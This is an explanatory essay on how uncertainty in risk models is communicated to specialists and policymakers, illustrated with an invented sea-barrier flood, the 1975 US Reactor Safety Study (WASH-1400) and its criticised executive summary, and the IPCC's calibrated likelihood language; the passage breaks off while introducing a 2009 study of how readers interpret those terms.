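# Expert rigour and policy usability in communicating model uncertainty

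## Why experts and policymakers need different versions of the same result

Risk analysts build models to estimate how often a rare disaster will happen and how much harm it will do. These models cover reactor accidents, climate change, asteroid impacts, pandemics and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Few such disasters have happened, and sometimes none, so the estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Specialists want to see those assumptions and the full range of estimates they allow. Ministers and regulators have to act on the estimate, often quickly, and then explain their decision to others.

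Analysts tend to present a result twice. The technical version is for specialists and includes the assumptions, ranges and methods. The policy version is for decision-makers and is usually a summary, a score, a phrase or a scenario. Each step from the technical version to the policy version discards information. Most of it would not have affected the decision, but some might have, and a reader who has only the policy version cannot tell whether anything important was left out.

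### The terms, and a flood to illustrate them

In an invented example, a coastal city sits behind two sea barriers, and a flood that got past both would cost £100bn. Engineers have two models of the barriers. In one, the barriers fail independently, and the chance of a flood in any year is 0.1%. In the other, a single severe storm can disable both, and the chance is 9.1%. After weighing the evidence, the engineers give the independent model a probability of 0.9 and the single-storm model 0.1. For £0.3bn a year, the city can hire a standby system that eliminates the risk.

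*Model uncertainty* is all the doubt about the engineers' result. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers they feed in, such as the height of surge that each barrier can withstand. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model has the right parts and connections. It dominates in this case because the engineers do not know whether to connect the two failures. Labels vary in the literature. Abrahamsson (2000), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*, a survey from Lund University in Sweden, follows a traditional scheme that uses "model uncertainty" only for the structural kind and adds "completeness uncertainty" for contributors to risk that analysts left out. Here both kinds count as structural uncertainty.

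Analysts also classify uncertainty by whether research can reduce it. They call it aleatory when it comes from chance, as with whether a severe storm arrives this year. Uncertainty about which of the two models is right is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a good enough study could settle it.

The engineers' full answer is a *distribution*, which gives every value the yearly flood probability might take and how probable each value is. A *point estimate* replaces the distribution with a single number. This could be the *mean*, the probability-weighted average, which is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%, or the *median*, the value with half the probability on each side, which is 0.1%. The 9.1% is the *tail*, the unlikely, extreme end of the distribution. An *interval* is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. A 95% interval for the flood must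 run from 0.1% to 9.1%, while a 90% interval can be the single value 0.1%, which leaves out the tail.

*Likelihood* is how probable an outcome is, and *confidence* is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. A second city might also face a 1% yearly chance of flooding, but with an estimate based on centuries of tide records. Both cities have the same likelihood of flooding, but confidence in the estimate is much higher for the second. Some organisations express likelihood and confidence in *calibrated language*, words with fixed meanings on a scale.

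Finally, a *counterfactual* is the alternative course of events that a model compares with what happened, or with what a policy would bring about. The estimate that the standby system prevents an average loss of £1bn a year comes from comparing it with a city that did nothing. Both sides of the comparison can be wrong. According to the National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), the main uncertainties in assessments of human health risk are in the baseline, where nothing changes, and in the projected effects of the intervention.

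### What each reader does with a result

The specialist checks the result, tries to reproduce it and looks for ways to improve it. Checking matters because different analysts can reach very different estimates of the same risk. Abrahamsson describes a benchmark exercise, run between 1988 and 1990, in which eleven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant and their estimates of its risk varied greatly. In studies of the transport of dangerous goods, differences in assumed accident rates, release probabilities and hazard areas could change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. A specialist who received only "1% a year" for the flood could not tell whether a colleague's 3% reflected better data or a different view of how barriers fail.

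Policymakers have to compare options, and they can rarely wait. The office of the New Zealand Prime Minister's chief science adviser (PMCSA) observes in its papers on risk that people often have to choose before anyone can gather all the evidence they would like. For the city, the standby system pays for itself if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 0.3%, since 0.3% of £100bn is £0.3bn. The city therefore needs to know whether the true rate is 0.1% or 9.1%, but the difference between 0.1% and 0.2%, though interesting to engineers, doesn't affect the purchase because both are below the threshold. For this reason, the National Academies would have regulators list the possible actions early, which makes it easier to see which uncertainties deserve study.

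The policymaker must also justify the choice, which requires reasons as well as a number. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as combining scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of each scenario's likelihood and severity. They argue that estimates alone give an incomplete picture, and that scenarios alone cannot support real trade-offs. For example, a city treasurer who knows only that "a storm could disable both barriers" cannot weigh that risk against the cost of a hospital.

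Deciding how much risk to accept is the policymaker's job alone. The Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, insists that an estimate of risk should be independent of the preferences of the decision-maker, whose attitude to risk comes in afterwards. An analyst can break this rule unintentionally by choosing which single number to report to the policymaker.

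### Mean, median and the value of finding out

In the flood case, the city's expected loss at the median rate of 0.1% is £0.1bn a year, and a £0.3bn system looks like a waste of money. At the mean rate of 1%, the expected loss is £1bn a year and the system is a bargain. The median and the mean are both correct summaries of the same distribution. The table gives the yearly cost of each option.

| Course of action | If the true rate is 0.1% (probability 0.9) | If the true rate is 9.1% (probability 0.1) | Average |
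|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nothing | £0.1bn | £9.1bn | £1.0bn |
| Hire the system | £0.3bn | £0.3bn | £0.3bn |
| Learn the true rate first, then choose | £0.1bn | £0.3bn | £0.12bn |

A city that wants the lowest average cost can decide whether to hire from the mean alone. The median doesn't work for this because it doesn't reflect how bad the tail is. If the engineers replaced 9.1% with 50%, the median would stay the same.

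An official might still prefer the median, because nine times in ten later research will show that the rate was 0.1% all along and that the city overpaid by £0.2bn a year. An official who hired the system on the strength of "1%" will then face an awkward hearing. To defend the purchase, the official needs a record of the tail as well as the mean, showing that the payment was insurance against a one-in-ten chance of something much worse.

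The mean also leaves out the value of learning more about the rate. If the city could learn the true rate before choosing, it would hire the system only when the rate was 9.1%, and its average cost would fall from £0.3bn to £0.12bn a year. Knowing the rate is therefore worth £0.18bn a year. A real study would be worth at most that, since studies seldom settle a question completely. The second city, which has the tide records, also has a mean of 1% and should also hire the system, but a study would be worth nothing there because the city has nothing more to learn about the rate. A policy version that gave only "1% a year" would be identical for both cities.

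The first city also should not wait for the study before hiring anything. An unprotected year costs £0.7bn more on average than a protected one, which is about four times what the study could save in a year. The sensible course, which nobody could work out from the mean, is to hire now, start the research and cancel the contract if the barriers prove independent.

The mean is a poor guide to some other questions. Someone planning for ten years might compound the 1% and arrive at a 9.6% chance of at least one flood. The right answer is 7.0%, because the city's annual rate, whether low or high, stays the same for the whole decade. Paté-Cornell also points out that the expected loss is an insufficient guide for risk-averse decision makers, who put extra weight on extreme outcomes. If the system cost £1.2bn a year, doing without it would be cheaper on average, but a city that a £100bn loss would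 ruin might reasonably pay for it.

A range is the usual remedy for a misleading single figure, and the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance for analysts in the British government, recommends ranges wherever possible. It also warns that readers may assume every value in a bare range is equally likely. For the flood, a reader who assumed an even spread across "0.1% to 9.1%" would infer a mean of 4.6%, more than four times too high. Marking 0.1% as the best estimate only partly helps, because readers may then imagine a triangular distribution that slopes down from 0.1%, which has a mean of 3.1%. When a distribution has two separate peaks, a sentence describing the two possibilities works better than a range, with or without a best estimate.

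### Paté-Cornell's six levels

There are several options between a bare warning and a complete distribution. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, arranged them as six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and asked when the most thorough treatment is worth its considerable cost. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, matched her levels to the methods engineers use and described where each one fails. The table applies the levels to the flood.

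| Level | What the reader learns about the flood | What it offers | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Name the hazard | Both barriers could fail | Enough for a zero-risk policy or a cheap, obvious precaution | Little effort, but no sense of scale |
| 1. Worst case | A loss of £100bn | Enough where the largest loss alone decides the matter | No probability, and someone can always imagine worse |
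| 2. Plausible upper bound | A 9.1% yearly chance | A cautious basis for design or for screening out small risks | An unknown amount of built-in caution |
| 3. Central value | 1% (mean) or 0.1% (median) | A figure for cost-benefit analysis | The reader must ask which central value it is, and sees no spread |
| 4. One risk curve | This year, a 1% chance of losing £100bn and a 99% chance of losing nothing | The probability of each size of loss, which a risk-averse reader needs | Some statistical skill, and no way to separate chance from ignorance |
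| 5. A family of risk curves | One curve for a 0.1% rate, with weight 0.9, and one for 9.1%, with weight 0.1 | A view of what research could change | The most reading, and the most work for the analysts |

Abrahamsson says upper bounds are by far the most common approach in many engineering fields, including fire safety. They work well enough for a single building, but not for dividing a budget, because ranking risks by upper bound can differ from ranking them by mean. Suppose a third city has a flood rate of exactly 2% and the same £100bn at stake. The first city would take priority because its upper bound is 9.1%, even though the third city's mean risk is twice the first's.

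Level 4 is a complete answer for many purposes, but it merges chance and ignorance into one curve. For the flood, that curve is the same as the one the city with the tide records would draw. Only the pair of curves at level 5 shows that research is worth £0.18bn a year to one city and nothing to the other.

More thorough uncertainty analyses require more computation. At level 4, analysts typically use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. Abrahamsson puts the running time at 400 to 50,000 times that of a single best-estimate calculation. Level 5 nests one loop inside another, the outer for what the analysts do not know and the inner for chance, which squares the multiple to between 160,000 and 2.5 billion. He noted that building the model often takes far longer than running it, and he expected faster computers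 to make running time matter less. Faster computers do not, however, reduce the effort readers need to understand the results.

The higher levels are not always better, because many sound decisions need no formal treatment of uncertainty, as Paté-Cornell herself says. The US Department of Energy's Guideline 2.5, *Treatment of Uncertainty*, written for systems that rank projects by risk, recommends effort in proportion to the value of the information. In the flood example, the study is worth £0.18bn a year, so a level 5 analysis for a few million pounds is easy to justify. One reason to do the fuller analysis once and store it is that anyone can derive the single curve, the mean, the upper bound and the worst case from the two curves and their weights, but no one can recover the curves from the mean.

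### How scientists and other readers picture uncertainty

Experts and policymakers also miss information when they read the same page, because they bring different ideas to it. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) reports a study in which researchers at Massey University in New Zealand and several partner institutions asked 31 people where the uncertainty in hazard science comes from. They wrote their answers on sticky notes, grouped them and, if they wished, drew links between the groups. Eleven participants were scientists. Ten, including planners, policy analysts and emergency managers, had either a science degree or a job in a science field, but not both. The other ten had neither.

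The maps grew more organised as scientific training and experience increased. Scientists focused on formal models of risk and likelihood, whereas lay participants spoke more about control and safety. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a lay reader who sees "1% a year" may well want to know whether anyone has the flood under control, which a distribution does not show.

The sample was small, and the researchers found six of the lay participants through two authors' social networks. New Zealanders also live with earthquakes, volcanoes and storms, and hear more about hazards than most people do. The researchers used the interviews to map beliefs about where uncertainty comes from and did not test how anyone would use a particular figure. Still, the interviews suggest that it is a mistake to treat policymakers simply as lay readers, since several people who work in policy fell into the middle group.

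Specialists also differ among themselves. For *Navigating scientific modelling and uncertainty* (2025), Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 New Zealand scientists who model disasters. Those who study hazards and risks, such as volcanologists and engineers, tended to quantify uncertainty with probabilities or confidence intervals. Those who study economic and social impacts more often accepted that some uncertainty could not be quantified and used scenarios or qualitative descriptions. The scientists had no generally accepted guideline for communicating uncertainty, which the researchers consider a key barrier to its use in decisions. An official who takes advice on one flood from a hydrologist and an economist may therefore receive two incompatible technical versions. Dhungana and colleagues recommend that scientists and decision makers work together throughout model development,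 which would at least reveal the mismatch early.

It is less clear whether candour about uncertainty damages trust. Earlier research that the Massey team reviews found that candour can increase trust, but also that people can use it as a reason to dismiss the message. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit tells analysts to be unapologetic, on the grounds that openness does not undermine trust in their work, but it acknowledges that decision makers can react badly and may feel that an analysis with large uncertainty is of no use to them. Much may depend on whether analysts also suggest what to do about the uncertainty. For example, "The rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9.1%" is discouraging, while "Hire the system now and find out whether one storm can disable both barriers" expresses the same doubt but gives decision makers a plan.

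### The trade-off, and when it disappears

A policy version is good enough for a decision if all the technical results that would produce it lead to the same best choice. For a city that minimises average cost and can only hire the system for one year or decline it, the mean is enough, but the median is not. If the city can also commission a study, the mean is no longer enough, because two cities with a mean of 1% should then act differently. The policy version has to contain still more if the city has a longer horizon or is averse to large losses. But every addition takes up the reader's time and creates another chance of misreading, and Abrahamsson argues that an analysis decision makers do not fully understand is not much use, however sophisticated. No summary is enough for specialists, because they need the full calculation to check it.

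Sometimes rigour and usability don't conflict. If the standby system cost £0.05bn a year, it would pay for itself even at the 0.1% rate. At £10bn, it would be too expensive even at the 9.1% rate, at least for a city that counts only average costs. In either case, no plausible rate would change the choice, so one line of advice is all the policymaker needs.

A layered document can also serve both readers. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit advises analysts to separate what decision makers must know from what they should or could know, and to open with the two or three caveats that most affect the result, explaining what each means for the decision. For the flood, the top layer, written for the minister, might read: "We recommend hiring the standby system, which costs £0.3bn a year and prevents an average loss of £1bn. Nine-tenths of that loss comes from a one-in-ten possibility that a single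 storm can disable both barriers. Research that settled whether this can happen would be worth up to £0.18bn a year." The two risk curves would follow for the engineer, and then the models, data and code.

This works only if the top layer makes sense on its own, because people will often read it without the rest. The toolkit describes how a message becomes distorted as it passes from an analyst's immediate client to others, who may receive the central number without its caveats. Officials who commission the work often ask for a "best estimate" because it is easy to pass on. A caveat in an annex does not get passed on with it, so the one-in-ten possibility has to appear beside the £1bn, preferably in a form that is hard for a busy colleague to remove.

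Layering cannot convey uncertainty that the technical version leaves out. If a landslide could also flood the city but neither model includes one, that uncertainty will be missing from every layer, and the pair of curves will make the analysis look more complete than it is. Where analysts know of large uncertainties they have not quantified, the toolkit advises them not to present a partial range as the final analysis, and suggests that it may be better to give no numbers at all if they have quantified very little. This is honest, but it leaves the policymaker, like the treasurer, with a scenario and nothing to weigh against its cost. Touzet and colleagues describe this kind of ignorance as especially large in advanced AI, because there is little historical data and developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work.

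## The 1975 reactor safety study and its executive summary

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers in the United States had to estimate the risk of a core meltdown in a water-cooled commercial reactor, which had never happened there. Even by 1978, the largest of these reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years in total. With no meltdowns in that time, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that meltdowns happen less often than about once in 100 reactor-years, and they needed a model to claim a lower rate.

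The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1972. Congress abolished the AEC before the study was complete, and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in 1975. The study, also known by its document number, WASH-1400, has a main report, eleven technical appendices and a twelve-page executive summary. The summary reached far more people than the rest of the study, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

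### Why the AEC wanted the study

In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident and commits the government to covering some of the rest. Legislators asked how bad an accident could be, and Brookhaven National Laboratory gave them a worst case of 3,400 deaths and $7bn of property damage. Experts polled by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) guessed that the chance was about one in a million per reactor per year, but nobody could calculate it. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a 1965 update assumed larger reactors and put the worst case at perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC looked for a reassuring probability to set beside that number. One estimate showed only that major accidents were no more frequent than one in 500 reactor-years, while another put the probability as low as one in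 10 quadrillion. The AEC did not publish the update.

By 1971 Senator Mike Gravel was asking to see it. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements, and Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. In August 1972 the AEC described the new study as a basis for its recommendations on extending or modifying the act. A policy statement that the NRC's chairman later sent to Congress makes this link explicit (Hendrie, 1979).

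The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study, and Saul Levine of its own staff to run it day to day. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4m. According to Wellock, Levine wanted a tool for regulators, while the AEC's general manager hoped to "bury" the Brookhaven report. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, was so wary of publishing any death toll that he at first opposed estimating consequences. Before Rasmussen had any results, Ramey also had a section added that compared reactors with cars, aeroplanes and lifts. This section became the executive summary, which therefore began as a case for nuclear power.

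### How the trees produce a probability

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A *fault tree* traces the failure of one system back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If any one cause is enough, analysts add the causes' probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If several causes must occur together, analysts multiply the probabilities, but simple multiplication is correct only if the causes are independent.

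Suppose a cooling system fails only when both of its pumps fail, and each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently, the system fails once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It stops the system 10 times in 10,000 demands, and independent failures add about one more. The system therefore fails about eleven times as often as multiplying the two pumps' failure rates would suggest.

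Rasmussen's team used fault trees to get the failure probabilities for the branches of the event trees. The table shows one real sequence, a power cut at the Surry plant in Virginia.

| Step | Probability of this step | Yearly probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The auxiliary water supply that should cool the reactor also fails | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
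| Nobody restores grid power within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power stays off too long for the systems that protect the containment building to work | 0.5 | 0.000003 |
| Pressure ruptures the building and releases radioactivity | 0.6 | 0.000002 |

The second row includes a shared cause. The auxiliary supply fails 4 times in 100,000 demands when grid power is available and 15 times in a power cut, largely because its electric pumps then depend on emergency diesel generators, one of which Surry's two reactors shared. An analyst who missed that connection would have put the chance of this core melt at 1.6 in a million a year instead of 6.

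When the team could not trace a dependency so exactly, it often calculated a low and a high bound and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The best-known example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which help to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three are independent, all of them fail once in a trillion attempts. If one single-rod failure in a hundred takes the other two with it, all three fail once in a million attempts. The geometric mean of these two bounds is once in a billion attempts.

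Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), an outside panel that later reviewed the study for the NRC, wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They argued that the lower bound was absurdly low and that nothing showed the truth lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the midpoint the study used. The engineers in the flood example also had two rival models, but they stated how much weight they gave each, whereas the control-rod calculation hid the weights in a square root.

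### One in 20,000 and one in five billion

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the one in a million that many regulators had assumed. It gave an error factor of 5 in each direction, for a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. For the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, the chance of a melt somewhere was one in 200 a year, with a range from one in 1,000 to one in 40. But its estimates of the consequences were much milder than Brookhaven's, because it expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant. The largest accident in the study would cause 3,300 early deaths and had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

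The study generally reported medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers took them for means and so underestimated the predicted failure rates. The study nearly always used log-normal distributions, whose long upper tail puts the mean above the median, and the gap grows with the error range. If one in 20,000 is the median of such a distribution and the factor of 5 marks a 90% interval, the mean is about one in 12,000. With a factor of 10, the median stays the same but the mean rises to about one in 7,500. Understating the error range therefore understates the average risk, even if the median is right.

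The executive summary did not give the one-in-20,000 figure until its eighth page. It opened with comparisons in which non-nuclear accidents, such as fires, dam failures and plane crashes, were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. A table gave an American's yearly chance of dying as one in 4,000 in a car accident, one in two million from lightning and one in five billion in a reactor accident. Elsewhere, the summary stated that an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in a US population centre.

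Two qualifications were easy to miss. The error factor appeared only in notes under the graphs, and the graphs counted only people who died soon after the accident. According to a footnote, this was because comparable long-term figures for other hazards did not exist. The main report has a table of the "individual risk of early fatality" from various causes, but the heading in the summary omits "early" and reads "average risk of fatality".

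The omission matters because radiation can cause cancer decades later. The summary covers cancers separately, and for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance it gives 170 extra cases a year, compared with the 17,000 that would occur anyway among the 10 million people exposed. At that rate, the accident would cause about 5,000 extra cases over thirty years. For the study's worst accident, the executive summary gives only the 3,300 early deaths, while CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, a page from a Canadian antinuclear group, also lists 45,000 fatal cancers.

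Congress had already heard a simpler version in 1974, when the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told legislators that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The NRC's press release of 30 October 1975 repeated the one in five billion figure and the factor of 10,000, and quoted the NRC's chairman calling the study "soundly based and impressive". The passages the NRC later reprinted from it contain no error range. By 1979 the presenters of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* were saying the study's major finding was that a "serious nuclear accident" was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, once in a million years. The summary had made that comparison only for accidents that killed at least 1,000 people, and a core melt somewhere among the 100 reactors was 5,000 times more likely.

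Some readers did not need the missing information. If the estimate of one in five billion were a hundred times too low, the true risk would be one in 50 million, still far below the risk from lightning. Someone who lived near a reactor and worried only about early death could have ignored the error range.

The renewal of the Price-Anderson Act was different because legislators deciding who should pay for an accident need to know how likely large bills are, and the expected cost changes in proportion to any error in the probabilities. The summary did include relevant figures, putting the chance of $1bn in damage at about one in a million per reactor per year, or one in 10,000 a year for 100 reactors. Comparisons with lightning and meteors do not help settle liability, but Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, said that supporters had used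 the study to help pass the act.

### The Lewis report

In 1977 Udall complained to the NRC that the study had created a misleading impression of certainty. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an official history (Bartel, 2016), Udall asked for an independent group to write a new summary, but the NRC set up a technical review instead. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the seven reviewers, who included past critics and defenders of the study.

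The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, because they had no way to weigh the study's errors in one direction against those in the other. The team had overstated the risk in some places, for example by giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. It had probably understated the risk in others, as with common-cause failures, and the reviewers did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing. But they were certain that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They wrote that a factor of 5 was too small, but they did not have time to work out a better one.

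The reviewers also found false precision in the analysis of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Four pressure-relief valves in the reactor had stopped working after five and a half hours because heavy use had drained their compressed air. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random, with five and a half hours as the average, and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

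The reviewers criticised the executive summary most harshly. They called it a "poor description" of the report because it did not convey the full consequences of accidents or put enough emphasis on the uncertainty. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the study. The public and policymakers read it far more widely than any other part of the report, so its faults mattered more than those of any appendix. The same danger arises with the summary of Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry.

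The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, disagreed in part with the verdict on the error bounds. Its report, cited in the *Nuclear Technology* paper *WASH-1400* (1981), concluded that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. There were too few reactor-years of experience for either side to prove its case. This lack of proof favours the reviewers in practice, because an error range should be wide when nobody can show that a narrow one is right.

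### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The NRC accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. In the statement Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs or requirements, provided that they took account of the criticisms and did not make the numbers the main basis for a decision. If they compared reactors with other hazards, they had to show the wide range of uncertainty. The NRC also barred anyone from sending out the study or its summary without the Lewis report and the new policy statement.

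The correction lost detail too. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". On the MacNeil/Lehrer programme a few days later, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe had "essentially been demolished", while John Taylor of the reactor builder Westinghouse denied that the NRC had really withdrawn its endorsement. Lewis explained that the review showed only that people knew less about the safety of nuclear power than they had thought, not that it was less safe. Inside the NRC, the effect went beyond what the policy statement asked for. The NRC's short retrospective, *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official there, as saying that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

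A model's comparisons can be more reliable than its totals because some errors cancel. If two reactor designs use the same kind of valve and it fails ten times as often as the data suggest, the risk estimates for both designs may be too low by about the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

But errors cancel only when they affect both options equally. Suppose an engineer must choose between the pair of pumps from the earlier example and a single better pump that fails once in 2,000 demands. If the pair fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, which makes them five times as reliable as the single pump. Once the engineer includes the maintenance mistake, the pair fail about 11 times in 10,000, and the single pump is about twice as reliable. An analysis that omits common causes overstates the reliability of designs with many backups, so it can rank the options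 wrongly. The NRC's instructions allowed for this by permitting comparisons only between accident sequences similar enough that the lack of data would not invalidate the result.

The comparisons in the executive summary failed that test. Estimates for plane crashes and fires came largely from records of real events, while those for reactor accidents came from trees, assumptions and expert judgement. An error in the trees therefore affected only the reactor estimates and could not cancel out. Rasmussen's team had some fairly robust relative results, such as which accident sequences contributed most to the risk, but the summary promoted the much weaker comparisons with other hazards.

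### Three Mile Island and the later studies

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread their instruments shut down pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had found in 1975 that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than engineers had assumed. Earlier safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, the Lewis group had endorsed the team's finding and criticised the NRC for doing too little about it in research and regulation.

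Defenders of the study can fairly count this as a success for the method. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group, later said that the study had captured every important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Still, Bartel notes that Rasmussen's team did not identify the sequence that occurred at Three Mile Island, and that the reactor there had a different design from the two in the study.

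The accident also gives little support to the estimate of one in 20,000. By 1978, regulators could count about 660 reactor-years of experience with water-cooled reactors in the United States and abroad. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 3%. At the upper end of the study's error range, one in 4,000, it was about 15%. A single accident is therefore mild evidence that the estimate was too low, though it is compatible with the whole range.

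The study's warning that small leaks deserved more attention than large ones was a relative result, so it was useful whether the true rate of core melts was one in 2,000 or one in 200,000. The executive summary omitted this warning, although it explained how a loss of cooling water could melt a core and compared the risks of reactors with those of meteors. Officials who read only the summary therefore did not learn which accidents to focus on preventing.

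After Three Mile Island, official commissions called for more risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gradually returned to it. The NRC's main successor to the 1975 study was *Severe Accident Risks*, known to engineers as NUREG-1150 and published in final form in December 1990. *Severe Accident Risks* analysed five plants separately instead of extrapolating from two reactors to 100. It presented the main results as distributions, marking the 5th and 95th percentiles as well as the mean and median, so that readers saw each estimate together with its range. The NRC had sought outside criticism by publishing a draft in 1989, and its peer review panel included both Rasmussen and John Taylor. The final results, which drew on more than 15 years of new data, were similar to those of 1975 but showed the plants to be somewhat safer.

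## Climate assessments: fixed words for likelihood and confidence

The NRC disowned its reactor summary more than three years after publishing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, tries to prevent that kind of failure. Its authors describe uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, and its member governments approve the summary line by line. Both safeguards work reasonably well for findings that models can quantify, but less well for the outcomes that would do the most damage, because models handle those worst.

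Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own. They work in three groups, which cover physical science, impacts and ways of cutting emissions. Each group's report has long technical chapters, a Technical Summary and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. The physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment came out in August 2021.

### The two scales

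*Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the volume's policy version, explains both scales in one footnote. The likelihood scale assigns each word a probability range.

| Word | Probability | Opposite word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
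| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |

Two more terms cover the middle: "about as likely as not" (33–66%) and "more likely than not" (above 50%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely".

The confidence scale measures how well a finding is supported. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence.

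The likelihood scale is too coarse at the bottom for rare catastrophes. The standby system in the flood example was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 0.3%, but 0.1% and 0.9% are both "exceptionally unlikely". The same label covers a core melt with a probability of one in 20,000 and a reactor accident with a probability of one in a billion. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster usually needs these distinctions, though a climate scientist describing next century's rainfall rarely does.

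### How governments approve the wording

Experts review each report's first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final draft. IISD's record of this spring's meeting, *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), explains that a plenary session then approves the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The IPCC has 195 member countries and works by consensus, so one determined delegation can delay agreement on a sentence for hours.

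*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes negotiations over the calibrated language at the online plenary of July and August 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the statement that humans had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. The scientists insisted that this was a fact, and delegates approved a narrower statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. In another paragraph, Saudi Arabia preferred "main" driver to "dominant", saying that "dominant" was not an IPCC term. The published summary defines a main driver as one responsible for more than half of a change.

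Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors had called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability could temporarily mask the difference.

None of these exchanges did much damage to the science. They also have a benefit the reactor summary lacked, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it in a negotiation. But the Saudi delegation regularly urged the meeting to delete text that nobody could quantify or at least clarify. A rule like that would first remove text about poorly understood disasters. The IPCC's guidance already discourages authors from presenting low-confidence findings unless the subject is of major concern, and such findings became rarer in the summaries from the fourth assessment to the fifth.

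### What readers make of the words

A fixed scale helps only if readers use it. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested this in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each likelihood word conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's conversion table, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

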